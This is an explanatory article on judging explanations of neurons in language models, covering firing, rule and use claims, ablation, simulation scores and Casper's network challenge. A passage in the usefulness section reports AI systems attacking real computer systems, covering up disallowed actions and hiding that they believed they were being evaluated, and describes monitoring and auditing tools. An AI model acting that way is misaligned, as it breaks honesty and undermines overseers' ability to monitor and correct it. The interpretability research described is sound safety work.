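# Judging a neuron's explanation: real activations, simplified rules and imperfect accuracy

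## What an explanation of a neuron claims

A neuron in an artificial neural network is a unit that takes in many numbers and puts out one. Researchers who study how trained networks work often write a short description of what a neuron responds to, such as table lamps or the names of cities. This description, called an explanation, may be an English phrase, a logical condition or a formula. It rarely matches the neuron's behavior exactly. Whether it is still good enough matters to anyone who wants to use it, for instance, to look for bias inside a model, edit something the model has stored, or assess a system's safety.

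### Neurons, layers and features

A neuron multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum, called the preactivation, through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a neuron with this function has weights of 1, −2 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5. If its inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the preactivation is 2 − 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the activation is also 1. If the second input rises to 2, the preactivation falls to −1 and the activation is 0. The neuron "fires" when its activation is above a stated threshold, often zero.

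A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs and pass their outputs to later stages. Most of this research is on language models that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called the MLP. Both blocks add their results to the running list. In GPT-J, the main model in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), the running list has 4,096 entries and each layer has 16,384 neurons, each with its own 4,096 weights.

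Nobody can name most of those 4,096 inputs, so even a complete list of weights explains little. An explanation skips the intermediate steps and connects the activation to something a person can recognise in the original text or image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) similarly defines the goal of most explanations as a human-readable approximation of the function from the network's input to the unit's activation.

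Some neurons are hard to describe briefly because they respond to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier by hand and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. This kind of problem led researchers to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few items at a time from a very large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a direction in the layer's activations and has its own activation on every token. The dictionary that Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* has about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the length of the running list. Like a neuron's activation, a feature's activation is a weighted sum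 passed through a nonlinear function, so researchers can explain the feature and score the explanation in the same way.

Neurons are still useful units for explaining a model, even now that sparse autoencoder features are available. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons almost completely account for how Llama-3.1-8B matches verbs to their subjects, which is roughly the number of sparse autoencoder features needed for the same task. They also note that a dictionary of features only approximates the model and leaves an error term nobody can interpret, whereas neurons are part of the model itself.

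### A phrase, a condition, a formula

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "years between 2000 and 2003" as its running example of an explanation, partly because the phrase is less clear than it looks. "Between" could include or exclude 2000 and 2003. The paper counts both years, and treats the phrase as shorthand for a set of strings that contains "the year before 2002" as well as "2001". Machine-written phrases are often looser. More than 30% of those in the large collection the paper audits contain the words "related to". Similarly, "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether mozzarella counts.

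A logical condition is less easy to read but removes that doubt. It joins yes-or-no concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, Mu and Andreas describe a neuron that responds to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The extra length can correct a misleading label. When limited to a single concept, their method labels unit 106 of the image classifier a bullring detector. With up to ten concepts, the condition includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excludes football fields, so the unit appears to detect sports grounds in general. The overlap between the unit's firing and the explanation (the area they share divided by the area that either covers) rose from 0.05 to 0.17, a large gain that still leaves most of the area unmatched.

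A formula predicts a number. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes neurons of GPT-J on prompts such as "12+25=" by adding together straight-line terms and waves in the two numbers *a* and *b* and in their sum. One such wave might be

c · cos(2π(a + b − 7) / 10)

where c sets its height. With c positive, the term is at its highest whenever a + b ends in 7, as with 3 + 4 or 12 + 25, and at its lowest whenever the sum ends in 2. The full formula uses waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and predicts the preactivation. Formulas and logical conditions of this sort are compact rules: short and exact in themselves, though the neuron follows them only approximately. A phrase needs a person or another model to turn it into predictions first.

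Early systematic work on such descriptions dealt with images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each unit of a classifier with more than a thousand visual concepts that people had labelled, and counted the unit as a detector if the overlap exceeded a low threshold of 0.04. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score a phrase for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automatically fitted rules to the neurons of a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe their own features, so that a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be described as "city names". In *Natural Language Autoencoders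 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described a token's whole list of numbers rather than single units, using one model to turn the list into text and another to rebuild it from the text alone. The text sometimes contains plainly false statements about the input, and according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), further training does not make them rarer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from decomposing models completely into understandable parts toward work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

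### One sentence, three claims

The explanation "this neuron is for years between 2000 and 2003" could mean three things. As a firing claim, it means that the neuron fires on those years and on nothing else. As a rule claim, it means that the neuron's activation is numerically close to the output of an exact rule, such as 5 for a year from 2000 to 2003 and 0 for anything else. As a use claim, it means that the model relies on the neuron for some job that depends on the year, such as completing "The year after 2001 is".

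Each of these can hold while the other two fail. The activations below are invented to show how, with a firing threshold of zero.

| Input | Rule | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 2001 | 5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 2002 | 5 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 2003 | 5 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 8 |
| 1999 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| pizza | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| $5.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 7 |
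| Does the model need it to name the next year? | | no | no | yes |

Neuron A fires only on the four years, so the firing claim is true. The rule claim is false because the rule is off by 4.9 on three of the years and by 4 on the fourth. The use claim is also false, since the model predicts the next year equally well without the neuron, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

Neuron B's activation is always within 0.2 of the value the rule gives. But the neuron is slightly active on every input, including pizza, so the firing claim is false at a threshold of zero. It is true at a threshold of 1, so a firing claim is incomplete unless it states the threshold. Here too, the model does not depend on the neuron.

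Neuron C fires on pizza and on prices, and its activation rises from year to year, while the rule gives every year the same value. Anyone who judged the explanation by the neuron's firing or by the rule would reject it, even though later layers use that rise to tell the four years apart. If the model processes "The year after 2003 is" with the neuron's activation set to 2, its value for the year 2000, it outputs 2001. Huang and colleagues propose this kind of swap as a test of whether a neuron carries a concept that the model uses.

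Real features can also respond to similar text but affect the model's answers differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary research notes, describes two features that both fire on the word "green" and look alike in the text that activates them most. When asked the colour of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. But when the researchers suppressed that second feature and asked for the hexadecimal code of green, the model gave the code for blue. A claim about what the model uses a feature for therefore has to specify the task, because "the model uses this feature for green" was true of the second feature only for the hexadecimal question.

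Knowing when a neuron fires also doesn't establish what it does. OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. Some explanations do include the neuron's effect. Singh and colleagues quote a rule from earlier work for a neuron in OthelloGPT: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then update B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent's colour. A record of activations can confirm the part before "then", which describes when the neuron fires, but not the rest, which describes what the neuron does to the model.

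### Changing the neuron to see what happens

To check a use claim, researchers interfere with the neuron while the model runs. In the simplest method, ablation, they set the neuron's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, let the rest of the model compute as usual, and compare the output with the original. For neuron B on the input 2001, zero ablation changes the activation from 4.8 to 0, while mean ablation, using the seven inputs in the table as the dataset, changes it to 2.9. The choice can matter because later layers may rarely receive a zero from the neuron, and the damage may then come from the unusual value rather than the loss of information.

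If ablating a neuron changes the output, the neuron mattered for that input. If the output stays the same, the neuron may still have contributed, because other neurons can compensate for its loss. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied six neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that together promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage. Removing all six shifted the probability of the model's preferred next token, which had averaged 0.57, by an average of 0.42, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. A researcher who had tested the six only one at a time would have concluded that the model used none of them. Such redundancy may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found no task on which intervening on a single neuron changed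 GPT-2 XL's behaviour.

A replacement test overwrites a neuron's activation with the value its explanation predicts. For neuron B on 2001, the researcher would replace 4.8 with the rule's 5 and run the rest of the model. If the output stays the same, the rule's error of 0.2 made no difference on that input. Singh and colleagues replaced neurons in whole layers of OthelloGPT with their fitted rules, and the model still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their averages, accuracy fell sharply. This comparison is needed because even a bad rule will pass the test if the neuron has no effect on the output. A replacement test is therefore informative only where ablating the neurons makes the model's output worse.

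Anyone judging an explanation of a neuron first decides whether it has to match the neuron's real activations, a simpler rule, or the neuron's part in the model's behaviour. They then measure how well the explanation meets that standard. The score will almost certainly be imperfect, and they have to interpret the gap, because it can come from a wrong explanation, a neuron with a second function, or small deviations that don't affect the model's behaviour. Finally, they decide which inputs the explanation applies to, and which tasks beyond the one that supplied the evidence.

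## Choosing what the explanation must match

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should match a neuron's real activations or a simpler rule, and some care mainly about whether it helps them monitor or repair the model. A score therefore means little unless its author says what they compared the explanation with.

### The neuron's real activations

Oikarinen and colleagues limit their definition to explanations of which inputs activate a neuron, and set aside explanations of how the neuron affects the model's output. Under their definition, whether an explanation is correct depends only on the neuron's activations.

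One argument for this standard is that researchers can observe a network far more exactly than most scientists can observe what they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher can compute a network's response to any input, repeat the experiment perfectly and change any part of the network to any precision. Measurement error might account for a physicist's prediction being 2% off, but it can't account for the gap between a predicted activation of 5 and an actual activation of 4.1, so the neuron's explanation is wrong by 0.9.

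Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend the requirement from single neurons to whole computations. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the model's own, over a chosen set of inputs. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only the same final output. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It could keep a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give 5,050. If the program keeps a running total, the multiplication formula is behaviourally faithful but wrong about the steps, because the program never multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100. Anyone who used the formula to decide where to edit the program would look for a step that doesn't exist.

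The definition requires a close match but doesn't specify how close. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and quote researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A maximally precise explanation would capture a lot of noise along with the useful signal. In their view, the right precision depends on the purpose. Guarantees about a safety-critical system may need a very close match, while monitoring or steering a model may need less.

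Whether an explanation is good can depend on whether it must match weak activations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. "The Titanic" is a good explanation if only strong activations count, but too narrow if all of them do. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and advises against relying on any single score.

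A model's average error in predicting ordinary text can't show whether a weak activation matters in a rare situation. A researcher might still ignore weak activations because Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss, a measure of this error, by just 2.9% in models that use only some of their neurons on each token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports this figure in a reply to Goodfire, but recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unexpected situations.

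### A rule short enough to understand

A complete list of weights is exact but explains little, so understanding seems to require something shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe good explanations as compressions that use regularities in the data. They add that brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list simplicity among the "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They describe several ways to measure it, including the number of things an explanation assumes and the length of its description, and note that different measures can rank explanations differently. To weigh simplicity against accuracy, they use the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version,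 an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability the explanation gives to what researchers observed, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity.

Suppose a rule predicts whether a neuron fires on 1,000 inputs. It makes every prediction with 90% confidence and is right on 900. Using base-2 logarithms, so that both terms are in bits, the first term is 900 × log₂ 0.9 + 100 × log₂ 0.1, or about −469. Adding a clause that corrects 20 of the mistakes, and raising the confidence to 92%, brings the term up to −402. The clause is worth adding if it takes fewer than 67 bits to state. A clause that corrects a single mistake gains only about 3 bits, but picking out one input from 1,000 takes about 10, so the best rule by this criterion leaves some errors uncorrected.

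Scientists also rely on idealisations, which are statements they know to be false but find useful. The textbook formula for a pendulum gives the time of a swing from gravity and the pendulum's length, and leaves out the width of the swing. A pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side takes about 0.8% longer than the formula predicts, and one that swings 90 degrees takes about 18% longer. People keep using the formula because they know roughly how wrong it is and when. The same defence works for a compact rule about a neuron, provided somebody has measured the rule's error against the neuron.

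Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter. They distinguish "ontic" explanations, which refer only to things that exist in the network, from "epistemic" ones, which may use idealisations to make something easier to understand or predict. They grant that epistemic explanations can provide useful rules of thumb, but they count only ontic explanations as mechanistic interpretability.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts when explaining it. In biology, a cell's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and also the product of a smaller mechanism in which ion channels open and close, and neither description is more real. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Rabiza (2026), in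 *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, similarly argues that practical interests determine how far an explanation breaks a system down, and that it usually stops at parts the field already treats as unproblematic.

Under these arguments, a rule can leave out detail, but it must still be about the network. Williams and colleagues cite a distinction that the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver draw between mechanistic models and merely descriptive ones, which don't aim to capture a system's causal structure. A formula fitted to a neuron's activations is descriptive until someone shows that its terms correspond to something the network computes, but it can still be a useful start. Williams and colleagues also refer to Craver's work with Gualtiero Piccinini on "sketches" of mechanisms, which evidence from behaviour can suggest before anyone has worked out the details.

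Neuroscience has a precedent for replacing a detailed model of a neuron with a short rule. Simulations of neurons in a rat's cortex track thousands of compartments and thousands of incoming connections. Neuroscientists searched for the fewest factors that would predict when such a simulated neuron fires as something touches the whisker of an anaesthetised rat. They needed only three: how far from the cell body the inputs arrive, how recent they are, and whether the neuron has just fired. Inputs arriving more than about half a millimetre from the cell body contributed little. The reduced model predicted firing with 97% accuracy, and the same computation appeared in seven simulated neurons with very different shapes. The model covers only that condition, and would need additional factors for a rat that actively moves its whiskers.

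The 97% measures how closely the reduced model matches the simulation. How well it predicts a living cell also depends on the simulation's accuracy, which the neuroscientists checked separately against experiments. Rules for artificial neurons likewise need to be checked against the network. If a researcher writes a rule and scores an English explanation only by how well it restates that rule, a perfect score shows only that the restatement is accurate. The score would be just as high if no neuron followed the rule, because the test doesn't use the network.

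### Why both links matter

Suppose an explanation and a rule each predict whether a neuron fires on 1,000 inputs. The explanation agrees with the rule on 95% of them, so it differs from the rule on 50. The rule agrees with the neuron on 90%, so it is wrong about the neuron on 100. How often the explanation agrees with the neuron depends on how many inputs are in both groups.

| Where the explanation departs from the rule | Inputs where explanation and neuron differ | Agreement with the neuron |
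|---|---|---|
| Only where the rule is right | 50 + 100 = 150 | 85% |
| On 45 inputs where the rule is right and 5 where it is wrong | 45 + 95 = 140 | 86% |
| Only where the rule is wrong | 100 − 50 = 50 | 95% |

The middle row is what we would expect if the two kinds of error were unrelated. In general, if the explanation differs from the rule on a share p of inputs, and the rule differs from the neuron on a share q, the explanation matches the neuron on a share between 1 − p − q and 1 − |p − q|.

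An extreme case illustrates the bottom row. Suppose the neuron fires on 100 of the 1,000 inputs and the rule is "it never fires". The rule is right on 90% of inputs but useless for predicting when the neuron fires. An explanation that picks out 50 of the 100 firing inputs, and no others, agrees with both the rule and the neuron on 95% of inputs. Scored against the rule, it loses marks on exactly the 50 inputs where it correctly predicts firing and the rule does not.

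The 95% agreement between the explanation and the rule doesn't show whether the explanation describes the neuron. If the rule matched the neuron on just 60% of inputs, the explanation would match the neuron on between 55% and 65%. The explanation's direct agreement with the neuron isn't enough either. A figure of 86% could come from a clumsy restatement of an excellent rule, which better wording would fix, or from a perfect restatement of a mediocre rule, which would need replacing. Researchers who explain a neuron through a rule, as they might with the rules fitted to OthelloGPT, should therefore report how well the explanation matches the rule and how well the rule matches the neuron. Since they have the neuron, they can also measure the explanation's direct agreement with it, so readers don't have to work out a range.

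### Usefulness

Some researchers care less about how closely an explanation matches a neuron than about what they can do with it. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well, and measures its progress with experiments. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommends testing methods on objective tasks that stand in for a concrete safety goal. One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction was more effective than more complex methods.

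Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift, partly because of recent incidents. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so someone who reads only their text may miss why they acted as they did. Meeting these needs doesn't require a complete account of the network. Anthropic already monitors models using tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

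Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that text descriptions trained to match a model's activations can also be useful. Their training rewards descriptions only for accurate reconstruction, and not directly for being true or readable. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and did better with the descriptions than without them. Because the descriptions can contain false statements, the team checked its audit findings with independent methods.

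The weakness of this standard is that a neuron can be useful even if its explanation is wrong. Suppose a company monitors a neuron explained as "questions about poisons" and raises an alarm whenever the neuron fires. In a trial, the alarm catches 38 of 40 dangerous requests. But the neuron might respond to the names of chemicals instead. The alarm would have caught the same 38 requests with a different explanation or none, because it depends only on when the neuron fires. The explanation matters only when somebody relies on it for a case outside the trial, such as a question about poisonous mushrooms that names no chemical.

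Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat practical usefulness as one form of a broader virtue, fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts observations that weren't available when it was proposed. The mushroom question tests fruitfulness, but the 38 successful alarms don't. They also warn that plausible explanations can turn out to be complete confabulations, and mention two research groups that explained the same model with contradictory mechanisms. Those explanations can't both be right, even if they might be equally useful for some practical purpose.

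Usefulness is a better guide to how much error to tolerate than to whether an explanation is true. An explanation that matches a neuron on 85% of inputs may be accurate enough for choosing which conversations a person should review, but much too inaccurate to support a promise that a system will never do something. Some researchers have the narrower goal of estimating how often the model gives the right answer, and the error they can accept depends on how precise that estimate must be.

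### Casper's second challenge

A puzzle from 2023 shows how these standards can lead to different verdicts on the same network. Stephen Casper published two small trained networks and challenged others to work out how they functioned. The second was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with one attention block and one block of 1,024 neurons. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. Its outputs for all 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs can be drawn as a square picture with one dot per pair. Casper had labelled the pairs with a secret function and held back about half of them from training. To win, contestants had to find that function and describe the network's mechanism. The network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly, and about 97.3% of those held back.

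Two researchers spent about 24 hours working out a mechanism. They first fixed the attention block at its average behaviour, so that it mixed the two numbers in the same proportions for every pair. This simplified network gave the same answer as the original on 92.9% of pairs. Inside it, they found two important quantities, each the sum of a value that depends on the first number and a value that depends on the second. The network answers 1 if both quantities are above their thresholds and 0 otherwise, and its neurons roughly compute this AND.

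The solvers tested the account by swapping internal values that shouldn't matter if it were right. For example, they replaced one above-threshold value with another, and everything outside the two quantities with values from other pairs. The original network still scored about 94%.

But the solvers did not find the secret function. They argued that the network had never learned it, and had mostly memorised a compressed form of the picture's shapes and filled in the gaps between pairs it had seen. If so, nobody could read the function from the weights.

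The solvers' account has two links, like the worked example above. The AND of the two quantities agreed with the simplified network on 97.9% of pairs, and the simplified network agreed with the original on 92.9%. Those figures imply that the account agrees with the original on between 90.8% and 95% of pairs, and the solvers measured the agreement directly as 91.5%. Anyone who saw only the 97.9% would have missed most of the error. When the solvers read the two quantities from the original network, with its attention unchanged, the AND reproduced 97.4% of that network's answers.

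The solvers did not regard the missing function as a failure. They had wanted to know what the network does, and didn't expect the function to improve their predictions of its behaviour. Casper declared the challenge solved, with a caveat. Casper agreed that the result was no loss for the field in general, but still considered it a limitation because it weakened the hope that networks contain neat programs and that people could learn about the world by studying a model's insides. Casper also wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries in the picture, when it had learned the horizontal bars so well.

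Later that year, another researcher argued that the network did contain a coherent algorithm. Each row of the picture, which holds all the pairs with the same first number, follows one of six patterns. For instance, some rows are a single colour, and others change colour once. Different groups of neurons appeared to control parts of these rows. One group, for example, pushed the right-hand end of a row toward 0, and another pushed a whole row toward 1. The sum of four hand-picked neurons, without the rest of the block, matched the network's answer on 98.7% of pairs. Attention also did more than the solvers had expected. Fixing all eight attention heads, which work in parallel, had left 92.9% of answers unchanged, but when the researcher left one head free, the figure rose to 97.1%. The network never made a mistake on rows of one colour and tended to make the most mistakes on rows with two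 changes, which partly answered Casper's question.

On this account, the network is closer to the secret function. The function uses three inequalities, one of which has its boundary where the two numbers add up to 133. Along that line, the combined input to one of the four neurons stayed roughly level, as it should if the neuron approximates the boundary. But the curves were rough, and the researcher was not certain that the account was even partly correct. They also suggested that both sides might be partly right, since the network could have learned the row patterns as an algorithm and found the places where the colour changes by interpolation. They added that if the new account was right and the old one wrong, a wrong explanation had passed the solvers' swapping test. Casper found the new account compelling and remarked that the two projects had produced fairly different pictures of the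 same process.

The secret function is a better short rule for predicting the network's answers than the solvers' account, with 98.6% agreement against 91.5%. Yet the solvers believe that the network never learned it. The function on its own doesn't predict the values inside the network, and it can't explain any of the roughly 180 pairs the network gets wrong. The solvers' account does make predictions about the inside. For example, it implied that the simplified network's mistakes should fall on pairs where one of the two quantities is close to its threshold, and the solvers' plot of those mistakes roughly confirmed this.

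## Scoring an explanation against real activations

To test an explanation against a neuron's real activations, researchers choose inputs, record the neuron's activation on each one, use the explanation to predict those activations, and compare the predictions with the real values. The steps are the same for text and image networks. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 earlier studies into this scheme. The studies made different choices at these steps, and some common choices can make a poor explanation look perfect.

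### The four steps

The test inputs should exclude the examples used to write the explanation, because an explanation can fit those and fail on everything else. Researchers also decide what counts as one input. For a language model, it can be a token or a whole passage. When a phrase had several tokens, Huang and colleagues used the highest activation among those tokens.

Recording the activations is easy. Some comparisons need a yes or no answer to whether the neuron fired, so researchers set a threshold, such as zero or a value that only the top 5% of activations exceed.

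Getting predictions from a phrase such as "city names" is harder. To decide which inputs fit the phrase, researchers have used datasets people had already labelled, paid people to rate inputs, or asked a second model. They have also had a model generate new inputs from the phrase and treated only those as fitting it.

The last step turns the activations and predictions into a score. The choice of metric matters most when a neuron fires rarely, as many do.

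### Explain, simulate, correlate

Current practice goes back to the method that Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2 in 2023. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), Bills's team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and found the five that activated each neuron most strongly. They showed GPT-4 those excerpts, with the activation on every token, and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on each token, given only the description and some new excerpts. The simulation score is the correlation between those predictions and the real activations.

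*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) follows the same procedure, and its simulator gives numbers from 0 (no activation) to 10 (very strong). Here is an invented example for the explanation "city names".

| Token | She | flew | to | Paris | then | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. Writing aᵢ for the real activations, pᵢ for the predicted ones, and ā and p̄ for their averages, it is

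r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The averages here are 2 and 3, so r = 63 / √(38 × 108), or about 0.98. A perfect score is 1, and 0 means that the predictions don't rise and fall with the activations at all. Doubling every prediction would leave r unchanged. R² is stricter about size:

R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

The squared errors add up to 26, which gives an R² of 1 − 26/38, or about 0.32. The predictions have the right pattern but are too high. If the researcher first adjusts them with the best-fitting straight line (multiplying by 0.58 and adding 0.25), R² rises to 0.97, the square of the correlation. A reported R² is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether they made this adjustment. Always guessing the average activation gives an R² of 0, and worse predictions give negative values.

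Bills and colleagues also checked some explanations by ablation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

Each change is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, which is 0 when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. If the average activation causes a divergence of 0.020 and the simulated activations cause 0.005, the score is 1 − 0.005/0.020 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the simulated activations preserved the model's output no better than the average activation did. Running this test on every neuron would have taken too much compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Because the explanations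 might have been helping GPT-4 in ways people couldn't follow, the team also confirmed that people preferred the higher-scoring ones.

Most scores were low. OpenAI found explanations scoring at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, and reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, GPT-4's explanations of randomly chosen neurons averaged about 0.12. Explanations of neurons that had done better in OpenAI's original scoring averaged 0.23, yet five members of the team, looking at the neurons' activations, rated such explanations 4.4 out of 5. An explanation can seem right to someone looking at a neuron's activations and still be of little use for predicting them.

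### Counting hits and errors

When a neuron either fires or doesn't, and its explanation either covers an input or doesn't, each input falls into one of four groups. It is a true positive (TP) if the explanation covers it and the neuron fires, and a false positive (FP) if the explanation covers it but the neuron doesn't fire. It is a false negative (FN) if the neuron fires but the explanation doesn't cover it, and a true negative (TN) if the explanation doesn't cover it and the neuron doesn't fire.

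The research group EleutherAI illustrates the two kinds of error with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad. It covers all the right cases, so recall is high, but also many wrong ones, so precision is low. The explanation "the word stop after don't" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

For example, suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs. A broad explanation matches those 100 and 100 others, while a narrow one matches 50 of the 100 and no other inputs.

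| Metric | Formula | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all inputs | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation | as above, with 1 for yes and 0 for no | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is nearly useless here, since "this neuron never fires" scores 0.99 for a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs. Precision ignores activations that the explanation fails to predict, and recall ignores activations that it predicts wrongly. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls for both kinds of error. So does intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure that Bau and colleagues used for image classifiers. F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).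 An IoU of 0.5 is equivalent to an F1 of 0.67, so one paper's F1 can't be compared directly with another's IoU without converting.

With yes-or-no values, the Pearson formula simplifies to

r = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

which for the broad explanation is 980,000 / √(200 × 100 × 9,900 × 9,800), or about 0.70. Its R² is 1 − 100/99, slightly below zero. As a literal prediction of 1 or 0, it has about as much squared error as guessing 0.01 every time. If the researcher changes the prediction for the 200 chosen inputs to 0.5, which is how often the neuron actually fires on them, R² rises to 0.49.

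Precision and recall can mean different things in different papers. Some papers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, rather than the explanation as a predictor of the neuron, which swaps the two terms.

### Sampling a neuron that rarely fires

Labelling all 10,000 inputs can cost too much, but a small random sample may contain no inputs on which the neuron fires. For this neuron, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the same problem with a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles but activates on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random validation set would probably mention neither.

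Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 of the highest-activating inputs and 25 random ones. In the worked example, the broad explanation correctly picks out all 25 top inputs, so its score can drop only if the random inputs include a false positive. False positives make up 1% of the dataset, so the chance of drawing none is 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78. In that case, the explanation has perfect precision, recall and correlation. Even with one false positive in the sample, the correlation only falls to about 0.96, far above the true 0.70, because the sample has 25 hits for that false positive while the full dataset has one hit for each.

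This kind of sample usually catches very broad explanations. If the explanation picked out 1,000 wrong inputs instead of 100, the sample would have only a 7% chance of missing them all. It is more likely to miss the error when the explanation is only moderately too broad and the neuron rarely fires.

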